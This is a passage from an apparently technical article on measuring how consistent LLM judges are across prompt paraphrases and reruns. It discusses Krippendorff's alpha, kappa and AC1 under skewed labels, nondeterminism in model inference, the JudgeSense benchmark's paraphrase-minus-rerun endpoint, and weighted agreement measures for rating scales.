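The drop is steeper when one answer is very common. In a large sample where the answers to two wordings match on 95% of items, alpha is 0.90 if half of all answers are yes, 0.72 if 90% are yes, and 0.47 if 95% are yes. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) found that Cohen's kappa, with two outcomes and two equally accurate raters, tends to have the same problem once one outcome accounts for more than 60% of cases.

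When every answer is the same, Dₒ and Dₑ are both 0, so alpha is undefined because calculating it requires dividing 0 by 0. Reporting alpha as 1 would be wrong, since a model that ignored the statements and always answered yes would produce the same data. It would be just as misleading to report 0, because no two answers differ.

If every answer but one is yes, alpha is exactly 0, whatever the size of the sample. The single no adds 1 to both the yes-no and no-yes cells, so Dₒ is 2/*n*. Dₑ is 2 × (*n* − 1) × 1 divided by *n*(*n* − 1), which is also 2/*n*. With 1,000 statements and three wordings, raw agreement would be 99.93% and alpha would be 0.

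A second no can change alpha substantially, depending on where it falls. If 30 answers to ten statements include two noes, alpha is 0.48 when both are on the same statement and −0.04 when they are on different statements. When one answer is this rare, alpha depends almost entirely on a few answers.

### Gaps between raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement

Published results often show a wide gap between raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. One of these, MT-Bench, contains 2,391 comparisons between pairs of replies, with human verdicts. On it, the judges' Cohen's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below their exact match, the share of verdicts identical to the human one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. These figures measure agreement with people rather than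 consistency across wordings, but the same correction for chance applies to both.

The researchers attribute the gap to this correction, arguing that MT-Bench has a balanced mix of three labels (first reply better, second reply better, tie) and therefore a chance agreement of about one third. The arithmetic does not support this. Kappa falls below raw agreement by

(1 − pₒ) × pₑ/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. With pₒ = 0.849 and pₑ = 1/3, the gap should be less than 8 points and kappa should be about 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require a chance agreement of 0.69, far more than a balanced mix of three labels can produce.

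This is probably because exact match leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement on the full set is about one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67%. By that estimate, roughly half of Gemini's gap comes from the ties and half from the correction for chance. On RewardBench, where each pair has one correct choice, the average gap was only about 10 points.

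Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report a similar gap between human judges on MT-Bench, where accuracy was 0.827 and alpha was 0.478. As they conclude, accuracy can be misleading because it ignores chance. But the two figures could describe the same answers only if chance agreement were about 0.67, so the treatment of ties may matter here as well. A reader should check that both measures use the same items before attributing a large gap to chance or skew.

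Raw agreement can also rise because a prompt narrows the range of answers. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared judges that assess how AI agents use software tools. When the prompt included the ground truth, pairs of judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts on average, with a kappa of 0.419. Without the ground truth, they agreed on 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.559. The benchmark's developers attribute the higher agreement to a prompt that narrowed the range of verdicts, not to consensus. The averages imply that chance agreement rose from about 0.64 to about 0.83. Disagreement fell by almost two thirds, but kappa rose by only 0.14. Paraphrases that all push a model toward the same answer could raise its raw agreement in the same way.

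### A rare safety label

Some researchers leave alpha out when the labels are skewed. In *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) asked four clinicians to compare synthetic counselling dialogues from four sources. Alpha ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 for the clinicians' rankings of competence, authenticity and two other qualities. The researchers considered alpha unreliable for safety because unsafe dialogues were rare, so they instead reported that the clinicians agreed on 91% of sessions.

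The 91% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many dialogues were marked unsafe. Two clinicians judged each of 100 comparisons, and each comparison included one dialogue from every source. The published unsafe rates, 0.5% to 3% depending on the source, correspond to about 11 unsafe marks in 800 judgments. If the clinicians disagreed on nine comparisons, at least nine of those marks were not matched by the other clinician. The two clinicians would then have marked the same dialogue unsafe at most once, and alpha could be no higher than about 0.17.

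Eleven marks are too few for a precise estimate, so the researchers had good reason to distrust alpha. But the agreement they reported consists almost entirely of dialogues that neither clinician marked. It provides little evidence that clinicians can agree on which dialogues are unsafe, which is the agreement a safety check requires.

### Is low alpha under skew a flaw or a warning?

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox in 1990, and the dispute has continued since. In *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2013) traced 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities to the assumptions behind common coefficients. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports a growing number of complaints about kappa and alpha since 2013, and cites a comparison in which 20 coefficients gave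 significantly different results on the same data.

Critics object that alpha depends on something other than the raters' performance. In both versions of the ten-statement table, the model splits on the same three statements in the same way, and only the seven clear statements differ. If those seven are all true, the model is right to answer yes to them, and critics find it odd that this lowers its score. They also reject how alpha defines chance agreement. Drawing slips from a bag describes raters who answer without looking at the items yet keep to the observed proportions of yes and no. Critics argue that people and models seldom make mistakes this way, and that a more realistic rater recognises most items and is unsure about a few.

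Krippendorff defends alpha on the grounds that researchers code texts to tell them apart, so the answers have to vary with the texts. In the skewed table, answering yes at random 87% of the time, regardless of the statement, would produce agreement on about 77% of pairs. The model's 80% is barely better. In the original table, where 57% of answers are yes, the same method would produce only 51% agreement, so 80% is much stronger evidence that the model is responding to the statements.

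On this view, the low alpha correctly indicates that the sample varies too little. Krippendorff's conditions for reliability data include a sample large enough to represent the diversity of the material. In *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011), he also developed two measures of how much information a data set holds about reliability, which he intended to accompany alpha. They are comparable to the power of a statistical test. A low alpha in a sample with little information would then mean that the raters' reliability is unproven, not that they have been found unreliable.

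RewardBench's standard loading program puts the correct reply first in every pair. Norman and colleagues found that in this order, Cohen's kappa was 0.000 for every judge. When one set of labels never varies, the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement, even for a judge that is right 95% of the time. After they shuffled the replies, kappa ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

Critics of kappa can cite this result as evidence that the kappa of 0 was wrong about the judges, which could recognise better replies all along. Its defenders can cite it too, because in the original arrangement a judge that always chose the first reply without reading anything would have had a perfect score. The data could not distinguish a good judge from a useless one until they were changed.

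The dispute is partly over what reliability means. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, argues that reliability coefficients indicate agreement between coders, and accuses him of redefining the term. Krippendorff wants to know whether the data are good enough to support conclusions. A researcher studying prompt wordings can use the raw disagreement, which is 0.20 in both tables, to estimate how many labels would change under a different wording. If the labels also need to separate true statements from false ones, the researcher has to consider alpha as well, and the skewed table gives little reason for confidence that they do.

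The critics are right, however, that a model's alpha on a data set with few noes cannot be compared with another model's alpha on a balanced one to decide which model is more sensitive to wording. Adding items that deserve a no helps test whether the model can tell yes items from no items, but the resulting alpha applies to the balanced sample. If the model will later screen material in which only one item in a hundred is unsafe, its alpha there may be much lower.

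### Gwet's AC1 and other alternatives

The best-known alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008. It has the same form as kappa, (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), but estimates chance agreement, pₑ, differently. Gwet reasons that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that a guess between two options matches another answer half the time, so chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. If π is the share of yes answers, AC1 estimates the share of guesses as 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the answers are evenly divided and approaches 0 when nearly all are the same. Chance agreement is half that share, 2π(1 − π).

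Another alternative, Bennett's S, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of available options, regardless of how often the raters use them. The coefficients give very different impressions of the two tables:

| | Original table | Skewed table |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and no answers | 17 and 13 | 26 and 4 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.59 | 0.13 |
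| Bennett's S | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), who include Gwet, use diagnoses of personality disorders to argue for using AC1 in practice. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. Kappa ranged from 0.565 to 1.000 and AC1 from 0.757 to 1.000. They prefer AC1 because it stays closer to the percentage of agreement.

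AC1's closeness to the percentage of agreement is not clearly an advantage, since that percentage can mislead, which is why it needs correcting. At a fixed level of agreement, AC1 rises as the answers become more one-sided. This is reasonable if a large majority of yeses means that most items were easy, but such a majority could also mean that the model tends to say yes. Suppose a model ignores every statement and answers yes at random 90% of the time. Its answers under two wordings would match on 82% of statements, and AC1 would be 0.78, while alpha would be about 0. Assuming that the items were easy is risky for language models in particular, because Takayama and colleagues found that many of them lean further toward yes when a question seeks agreement.

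*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns against applying the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", to AC1. A researcher who switches from kappa to AC1 and keeps the labels may report an improvement that comes entirely from the change of formula.

Hayes and Krippendorff point out a different weakness in Bennett's S: unused categories inflate it. If the instructions had offered five options and the model had still used only two, chance agreement would be 0.2 instead of 0.5, and S would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 for the same answers.

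A researcher can calculate agreement separately for each answer rather than look for a better single number, as Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended in response to their own paradox. In the original coincidence table, 14 of the 17 in the yes row are in the yes-yes cell, so when the model answers yes under one wording, the chance of a yes under another is 0.82. For no, it is 10/13, or 0.77. In the skewed table, the chance is 23/26, or 0.88, for yes, but only 1/4 for no. If the model calls a statement false under one wording, it will usually call the same statement true under another, which neither the raw agreement of 0.80 nor the alpha of 0.16 shows.

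## How much of the disagreement comes from wording and how much from rerunning the model?

When a model answers yes under wording A and no under wording B, the answers also come from separate runs. Some models change their answers even when a researcher sends the same prompt twice, so the ten-statement table cannot show whether the split answers to statements 8, 9 and 10 come from the wording or from chance. To find out, the researcher has to repeat each prompt unchanged and measure *rerun agreement*, the agreement between a model's answers to the same prompt across runs. If paraphrase agreement and rerun agreement are both 0.80, there is no sign that the rewording added disagreement.

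### Why identical prompts get different answers

The software that runs a language model usually draws each token at random, so if "yes" has a probability of 0.7, the answer will be yes in about 70% of runs. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the answer should never change, but in practice it often does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, call the random draw intentional non-determinism and the remaining variation unintentional.

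Much of the unintentional variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. An identical batch gives an identical result, but users can't control how busy the server is. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is ranked as more probable, and that token then affects the rest of the answer.

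Answers can also diverge when a server reuses stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this effect by sending every request alone, so that batches could not vary. Software can enforce a fixed order of calculation, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. According to *LLM-42* (2026), deterministic operation is used mostly for debugging and verification.

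A provider can also change the model or its software without changing the model's name. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer models, every hour for more than four months. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. If a researcher runs wording A before such a change and wording B after it, the effect of the change will look like an effect of wording. Running all the prompts close together in time reduces this risk.

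### How much answers vary between runs

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made the answers identical. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

How much a judge's verdicts change between reruns depends heavily on the model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature 0 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' replies to difficult prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever varied, so most verdicts were very stable and the changes came from a small group of close calls.

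*The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar pattern at a temperature of 1. Two judges each compared the same two replies 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly three questions in ten, but on one question 56% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common one. The order of the replies varied at random between trials, so some of the changes may come from the order rather than from rerunning the model.

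Yagubyan's flip rate differs from how often two runs disagree. If 10% of the answers to a yes/no item differ from the most common one, two runs disagree 18% of the time.

*Rating Roulette* used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between reruns. Three open models each judged the same material three times with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, they labelled summaries as factually consistent or inconsistent with an article. On MT-Bench, they chose the better of two conversations or called a tie.

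| Judge | Alpha across reruns, SummaC | Alpha across reruns, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. Adding worked examples to the SummaC prompt, or asking the models to reason step by step, barely changed alpha.

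Llama's alpha on the SummaC prompt is 0.33 even when the wording doesn't change at all. If a study found the same alpha across several wordings of that prompt, it couldn't conclude from that value alone that the model is very sensitive to wording.

Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning off sampling to reduce disagreement between runs hurts performance, but their evidence is weak. Without sampling, accuracy on SummaC was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average single sampled run, which is no more than about one standard deviation of the differences between runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs made a larger difference, raising accuracy 1.2 to 2.5 points above that average.

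### Subtracting rerun agreement

JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, uses its four answers per item, two under wording A and two under wording B, to separate the two sources of disagreement. Comparing A with B gives paraphrase agreement. Comparing each wording with its own repeat gives two values of rerun agreement, which the researchers average. Their main result, or endpoint, is

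paraphrase agreement − rerun agreement

A negative value means that changing the wording lowers agreement more than repeating the same prompt does. For example, when rating coherence, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same rating on 79.2% of items when the wording changed and on 99.8% when the same prompt was repeated. The difference is −0.206, so nearly all of its disagreement came from the wording.

The 880 items come from existing data sets with human labels. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges, all but one at temperature 0. For the two tasks that compare candidates, they presented each pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first candidate would be right only half the time.

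| Task | Items | Decision | Judges averaged | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | Rate a summary from 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Factuality | 250 | Is a statement correct? | 24 | −0.057 |
| Preference | 130 | Which of two responses is better? | 20 | −0.045 |
| Relevance | 250 | Which of two passages better fits a query? | 24 | −0.034 |

On average, rewording the instruction changed about 18 more coherence ratings per 100 than repeating it did, but only three or four more relevance choices per 100. Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks arises because coherence is rated on a five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. The averages exclude judges with low rerun agreement on a task and two judges with too few preference answers.

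### What the difference measures

Suppose that for one item, a judge gives answer *k* with probability *p*ₖ under wording A and *q*ₖ under wording B, and that the runs are independent. Two answers match if both are the first option, or both are the second, and so on. This gives:

- paraphrase agreement: Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ
- rerun agreement under A: Σ*p*ₖ²
- rerun agreement under B: Σ*q*ₖ²

Subtracting the average rerun agreement from the paraphrase agreement gives

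Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ − ½(Σ*p*ₖ² + Σ*q*ₖ²) = −½Σ(*p*ₖ² − 2*p*ₖ*q*ₖ + *q*ₖ²) = −½Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

The endpoint is therefore minus half the sum of the squared differences between the two answer distributions, averaged over items.

Take a judge that answers yes to a statement with probability 0.9 under wording A and 0.6 under wording B:

- Its answers to A and B match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.
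- Two answers to A match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- Two answers to B match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

The average rerun agreement is 0.67, so the difference is 0.58 − 0.67 = −0.09. The formula gives the same result, because the probabilities of yes and no each differ by 0.3 and −½(0.3² + 0.3²) = −0.09.

Here "yes" is the more likely answer under both wordings, yet the endpoint is negative, so a wording that only makes the judge more or less consistent still counts as having an effect.

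For yes/no questions, the endpoint is minus the average squared change in the probability of yes. The factuality result of −0.057 could mean that rewording fully reverses the answer on 5.7% of statements and leaves the rest unchanged, or that it shifts the probability of yes by about 24 percentage points on every statement. The first description is closer to the truth, because most judges had rerun agreement close to 1 on factuality, so their answers were nearly fixed under each wording.

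### Why both wordings need repeats

The derivation works only if the researcher repeats both wordings. With the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the difference would be 0.58 − 0.82 = −0.24 if only wording A were repeated, and 0.58 − 0.52 = +0.06 if only wording B were. The positive result would make it look as if rewording the prompt had made the judge more consistent.

Such differences occur in real data. On the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rerun agreement was 0.685 under one wording in each pair and 0.893 under the other, largely because one wording produced more unusable answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) gives another example from Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 compared two models' replies to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and Yorke repeated each set on the same day, using a fixed version of the model at temperature 0.

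Repeating the default instructions changed the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Repeating instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning changed it on 5.6%, and switching from the default to these verdict-only instructions changed it on 41.6%. The increase attributable to the instructions is the switching rate minus a baseline rate from repeated runs. It is 20.5 percentage points with the default baseline, 36.0 points with the verdict-only baseline, and 28.2 points with the average of the two.

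Some of Yorke's instructions change the criteria or the format of the answer, so they are not paraphrases. But the results show how much disagreement a study can wrongly attribute to a change of instructions. Adding a short description of the task as coding assistance changed 23.3% of outcomes, while repeating the same instructions changed about 19.5% on average. More than four fifths of the apparent effect would therefore have occurred without the description.

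The subtraction also assumes that the runs are independent. This assumption could fail if an exact repeat reuses stored calculations that a reworded prompt cannot. Two runs of the same prompt might then match more often than independent runs would, which would exaggerate the effect of the wording.

### A test against zero

A squared difference cannot be negative, so the expected endpoint cannot be above 0. It is exactly 0 only if the two wordings produce identical answer probabilities for every item, which almost never happens with a judge whose answers vary at all. A shift of one percentage point in the probability of yes on every item would give an endpoint of −0.0001, which is too small to matter in practice but would differ significantly from 0 in a large enough study.

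Individual estimates can still be positive by chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a difference of +0.008 on relevance, but the interval, from −0.004 to 0.022, includes zero, so this is not evidence that rewording improved its consistency.

Bellibatlu and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of zero effect on all four tasks, but they acknowledge that this mostly shows they had enough data. They also tested whether the effect exceeds 0.02, or two additional changed answers per 100 items. When they allowed for similarities between judges from the same company, coherence and factuality passed this test, but preference and relevance did not. The threshold is a judgment about what matters in practice, and they chose it after seeing the first judge's results.

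### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording

Subtracting rerun agreement from paraphrase agreement removes the disagreement that would occur without a rewording, but it does not recover wording differences that random variation masks. Suppose a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gives opposite answers to two wordings on 20 of 100 yes/no items. Its paraphrase agreement is 0.80 and its rerun agreement is 1, so the difference is −0.20.

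Suppose we replace a random half of the judge's answers with coin tosses. On the 20 sensitive items, the probability of yes becomes 0.75 under one wording and 0.25 under the other, instead of 1 and 0. Overall paraphrase agreement falls to 0.575 and rerun agreement to 0.625. The difference is now only −0.05, although the judge is less consistent and its underlying response to the wordings has not changed.

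JudgeSense contains a similar pair of results for coherence:

| Judge | Paraphrase agreement | Rerun agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (dated version) | 0.628 | 0.630 | −0.002 |

Both judges ran at temperature 0, and they changed their ratings about equally often when the wording changed. Llama's changes came entirely from the wording, but DeepSeek changed its ratings about as often when the same prompt was rerun. Rewording therefore added almost nothing to DeepSeek's disagreement, but DeepSeek is still not a stable judge, because a user would get a different rating on more than a third of the items.

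Random sampling can also make it possible to detect an effect of wording that can't be seen at temperature 0. If the probability of yes is 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another, a judge that always takes the most probable answer outputs yes for both, so the measured difference is 0. The estimate therefore applies to the settings the judge ran with, and may be higher or lower under others.

### The 0.90 bar

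Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a judge's result on a task when its rerun agreement is below 0.90. They adopted this rule after a pilot in which a misconfigured setting reduced rerun agreement to 0.864 and hid the entire effect. The rule excludes 11 of the 98 judge-task combinations, including 6 of the 25 for coherence.

One objection to the rule is that it selects results by rerun agreement, which is also subtracted to calculate the endpoint. Keeping only high values therefore tends to favour more negative endpoints. Chance alone can produce this effect, because a judge whose repeated answers happen to match unusually often is more likely to pass and will also have a more negative endpoint.

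The researchers acknowledge the problem and report the averages both ways:

| Task | With the 0.90 bar | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 | −0.158 |
| Factuality | −0.057 | −0.057 |
| Preference | −0.045 | −0.042 |
| Relevance | −0.034 | −0.039 |

The cutoff makes the drop in agreement on coherence larger, but that drop is by far the largest with or without it. A fixed cutoff also cannot cleanly separate noisy judges from reliable ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on coherence with a rerun agreement of 0.902, and the small difference of −0.062 between its paraphrase and rerun agreement may partly reflect noise. But its paraphrase agreement of 0.840 was the fourth highest of the 25 judges, which is better evidence of stability than the difference alone. Readers need the rerun agreement, the paraphrase agreement and the difference to interpret results like this one.

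### The same judge inside an agent harness

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent, with the same items and wordings as in the direct calls. The harness sent items in batches of fifty, and the researchers could not set the temperature.

| Task and method | Paraphrase agreement | Rerun agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
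| Coherence, direct call | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Coherence, harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | −0.124 |
| Factuality, direct call | 0.956 | 1.000 | −0.044 |
| Factuality, harness | 0.900 | 0.910 | −0.010 |

With the harness, Haiku's coherence ratings changed on 44% of items when the wording changed, compared with about 21% in direct calls. The difference in the last column shrank because rerun agreement fell even further than paraphrase agreement, not because Haiku became less sensitive to wording. The differences for preference and relevance also shrank, by about 85% and 50%.

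The experiment tested one model in one harness and does not show why rerun agreement fell. The coherence result would also miss the 0.90 threshold. Still, the experiment is a good reason to measure a judge in the system where it will be used, and to report rerun agreement alongside the difference.

### The same comparison with alpha

Researchers can compute Krippendorff's alpha twice, once across repeated runs of the same wording and once across different wordings. Barrie and colleagues' Prompt Stability Score allows both calculations. If alpha is clearly lower across wordings than across reruns, the wording adds disagreement.

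Suppose a judge answers many yes/no items twice under each of two wordings. Its answers match 90% of the time across reruns of the same wording and 80% of the time across wordings, and half of all answers are yes. Two answers drawn at random would differ half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80 across reruns and 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60 across wordings.

The gap in alpha is 0.20, twice the gap in raw agreement. When both alphas use the same expected disagreement, Dₑ,

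alpha across wordings − alpha across reruns = (paraphrase agreement − rerun agreement) / Dₑ

If 80% of the answers were yes, Dₑ would be 0.32 and the two alphas would be about 0.69 and 0.38. The gap would grow to 0.31 even though the judge changed no more answers. Gaps in alpha are therefore hard to compare between tasks with different mixes of answers, and a study should also report the raw difference in disagreement. Calculating Dₑ from all the answers together gives both alphas the same baseline, even if the judge is stricter under one wording than another.

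The researcher should not compute a single alpha from all four sets of answers. Of the six pairs of sets, two compare reruns of the same wording and four compare different wordings. In the example with equal numbers of yes and no answers, the combined alpha would be 0.67, which does not measure either kind of agreement separately.

Rerun agreement is also a useful baseline for other comparisons. Yorke found that Cohen's kappa between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 0.435 to 0.549, but kappa between unchanged runs of GPT-4.1 was itself only 0.763.

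Another approach is to run each wording many times and compare the most common answers. Yagubyan ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each and found that the most common verdict changed in 25% of cases. Using the most common answer removes much of the random variation, but when a judge's verdicts on an item are almost evenly split, two sets of 20 runs with the same wording can also have different majorities. The comparison therefore still needs two such sets as a baseline.

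## What changes when the answers are ratings on a scale?

Nominal alpha treats every change of rating, however small, as a complete disagreement. For ratings, a researcher can give each pair of different answers a weight, called the *distance*, that grows with the gap between them. The formula for alpha stays the same, but observed and expected disagreement are now average distances rather than shares of mismatched pairs.

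### Nominal, interval and ordinal distance

Suppose a judge rates the coherence of five summaries from 1 to 5 under two wordings:

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Wording B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Wording B adds a point to every rating except the last, which is already at the top of the scale.

The nominal distance is 0 if two answers match and 1 if they don't. The interval distance is the squared difference between the two numbers.

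The ordinal distance counts answers instead of points. To find it, the researcher counts the answers in the whole sample that lie between the two ratings, adds half of the answers at each of the two ratings, and squares the total. If *n*ᵢ is the number of times rating *i* occurs, the formula that Krippendorff gives for ratings *i* and *j* is

(*n*ᵢ + … + *n*ⱼ − (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ)/2)²

The ten ratings above are one 1, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and three 5s. The distance between 1 and 2 is (1 + 2 − 1.5)² = 2.25, and the distance between 4 and 5 is (2 + 3 − 2.5)² = 6.25. A one-point change at the top of the scale therefore counts nearly three times as much as one at the bottom, because more ratings are at the top.

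The three distances give these results:

| Distance | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Ordinal | 3.30 | 17.56 | 0.81 |
| Interval | 0.80 | 4.09 | 0.80 |

The observed disagreement is 0.80 for both nominal and interval data because four of the five ratings changed, each by exactly one point. The alphas differ because the expected disagreement is larger for interval data. Two ratings drawn at random from the ten are often two, three or four points apart, so a one-point change is small by comparison.

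The ordinal distance can differ sharply from the numerical gap. In one of Krippendorff's examples, where most answers are between 1 and 3, the distance between 1 and 2 is 121, while the distance between 4 and 6 is 16. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI-assisted peer review, uses ordinal alpha because its distances depend on how often each score is used. If a human gives a paper a 4 and a model gives it a 6, the disagreement counts for more when many other scores lie between them.

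When most changes are small, ordinal alpha is usually higher than nominal alpha. *Rating Roulette* states that the ordinal distance often produces a lower alpha because it increases the observed disagreement, but it also increases the expected disagreement, and alpha depends on the ratio of the two. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) compared three-point ratings from people and five models. They calculated both alphas for 15 pairs of raters, and ordinal alpha was higher for all 15.

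### Threshold shifts

Now suppose a summary needs a rating of 4 to pass. Two of the five summaries pass under wording A and three under wording B, so the change in wording raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%. This happens even though the ordinal and interval alphas are both at least 0.80, a level many researchers accept as reliable.

The Pearson correlation between the two rows is 0.97, but it is even less informative about the shift, because adding the same number to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged. Interval alpha does fall when the ratings shift. Its observed disagreement equals the square of the average shift plus the variance of the individual changes, which here is 0.64 + 0.16, so the shift accounts for four fifths of the disagreement. If we subtract 0.8 from each rating under wording B, interval alpha rises to 0.96.

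If a change of wording shifts all the ratings up or down, alpha falls only slightly when the items vary widely. For example, if a large sample is spread evenly over ratings of 1 to 9 on a ten-point scale and a second wording adds one point to each rating, interval alpha is 0.93. Yet one item in nine changes from fail to pass, wherever the pass mark is set. A study should therefore report the average shift, with its sign, and the pass rate under each wording.

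Real LLM judges show such shifts. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had judges rate the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3. They varied only the text around the scoring rules, using three paraphrases at each of five levels of politeness, from rude to deferential. With neutral wording, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored passages an average of 0.54 points higher than people did. When the wording was very rude or very polite, it became stricter and its agreement with people rose by about 0.05 on a weighted kappa.

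Zhang and Li interpret the increase as a change in strictness, not an improvement in judgment. If the human raters had been more lenient than DeepSeek, the same shift would have lowered agreement. The rude versions also discouraged explanations, so they differed in more than tone. Most of the other judges changed little, but one very polite paraphrase reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. The other two equally polite paraphrases did not, so averaging over paraphrases would have hidden most of this drop.

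A prompt can change the scores without clearly changing the ranking. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), asking judges to adopt a strict role lowered scores by an average of 0.75 on Korean essays and 0.61 on summaries, with no statistically clear effect on rankings. Asking them to be lenient barely changed the scores. The experiment shows how an accidental hint of strictness in a paraphrase could affect ratings, although a strict role is not itself a paraphrase of a neutral one.

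Average ratings can differ substantially even when alpha is very high. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) rated the toxicity of 521 sentences with 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale. After they converted all the ratings to a scale of 1 to 7, alpha across the combinations was 0.96, but average ratings differed by up to 1.08 points between combinations. They also report the average signed error, which makes such differences visible.

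The consequences can be serious when a score decides whether someone passes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 judges on 977 Portuguese essays. The judges' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the essays passed under the human scores but failed under one severe judge. These differences were between models, but Sunkavalli also tested a paraphrased scoring guide. It largely preserved the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89), but much less so in English (0.56).

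Correcting the average shift only partly helps. After Sunkavalli estimated the severe judge's shift from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it, the judge still wrongly failed 10% of essays and wrongly passed 16%. On two of four English essay sets, judges were also relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, so no single correction could fit all the essays. A researcher can check for this in a paraphrase study by calculating the shift separately for low, middle and high ratings.

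### Weighted kappa on a five-point scale

Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight. With quadratic weights, the weight is the squared difference between ratings, as in interval alpha. In the five-summary example, quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.80, almost the same as interval alpha. With the same proportions in a large sample, kappa would stay at 0.80 and alpha would be 0.78, because kappa still estimates chance from each wording's own ratings.

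On JudgeSense's coherence task, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the 25 judges had a median exact agreement of 0.760 and a median quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.820. Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave the same rating on 84.8% of items and had a weighted kappa of 0.941. The researchers conclude that most rating changes were by a single point.

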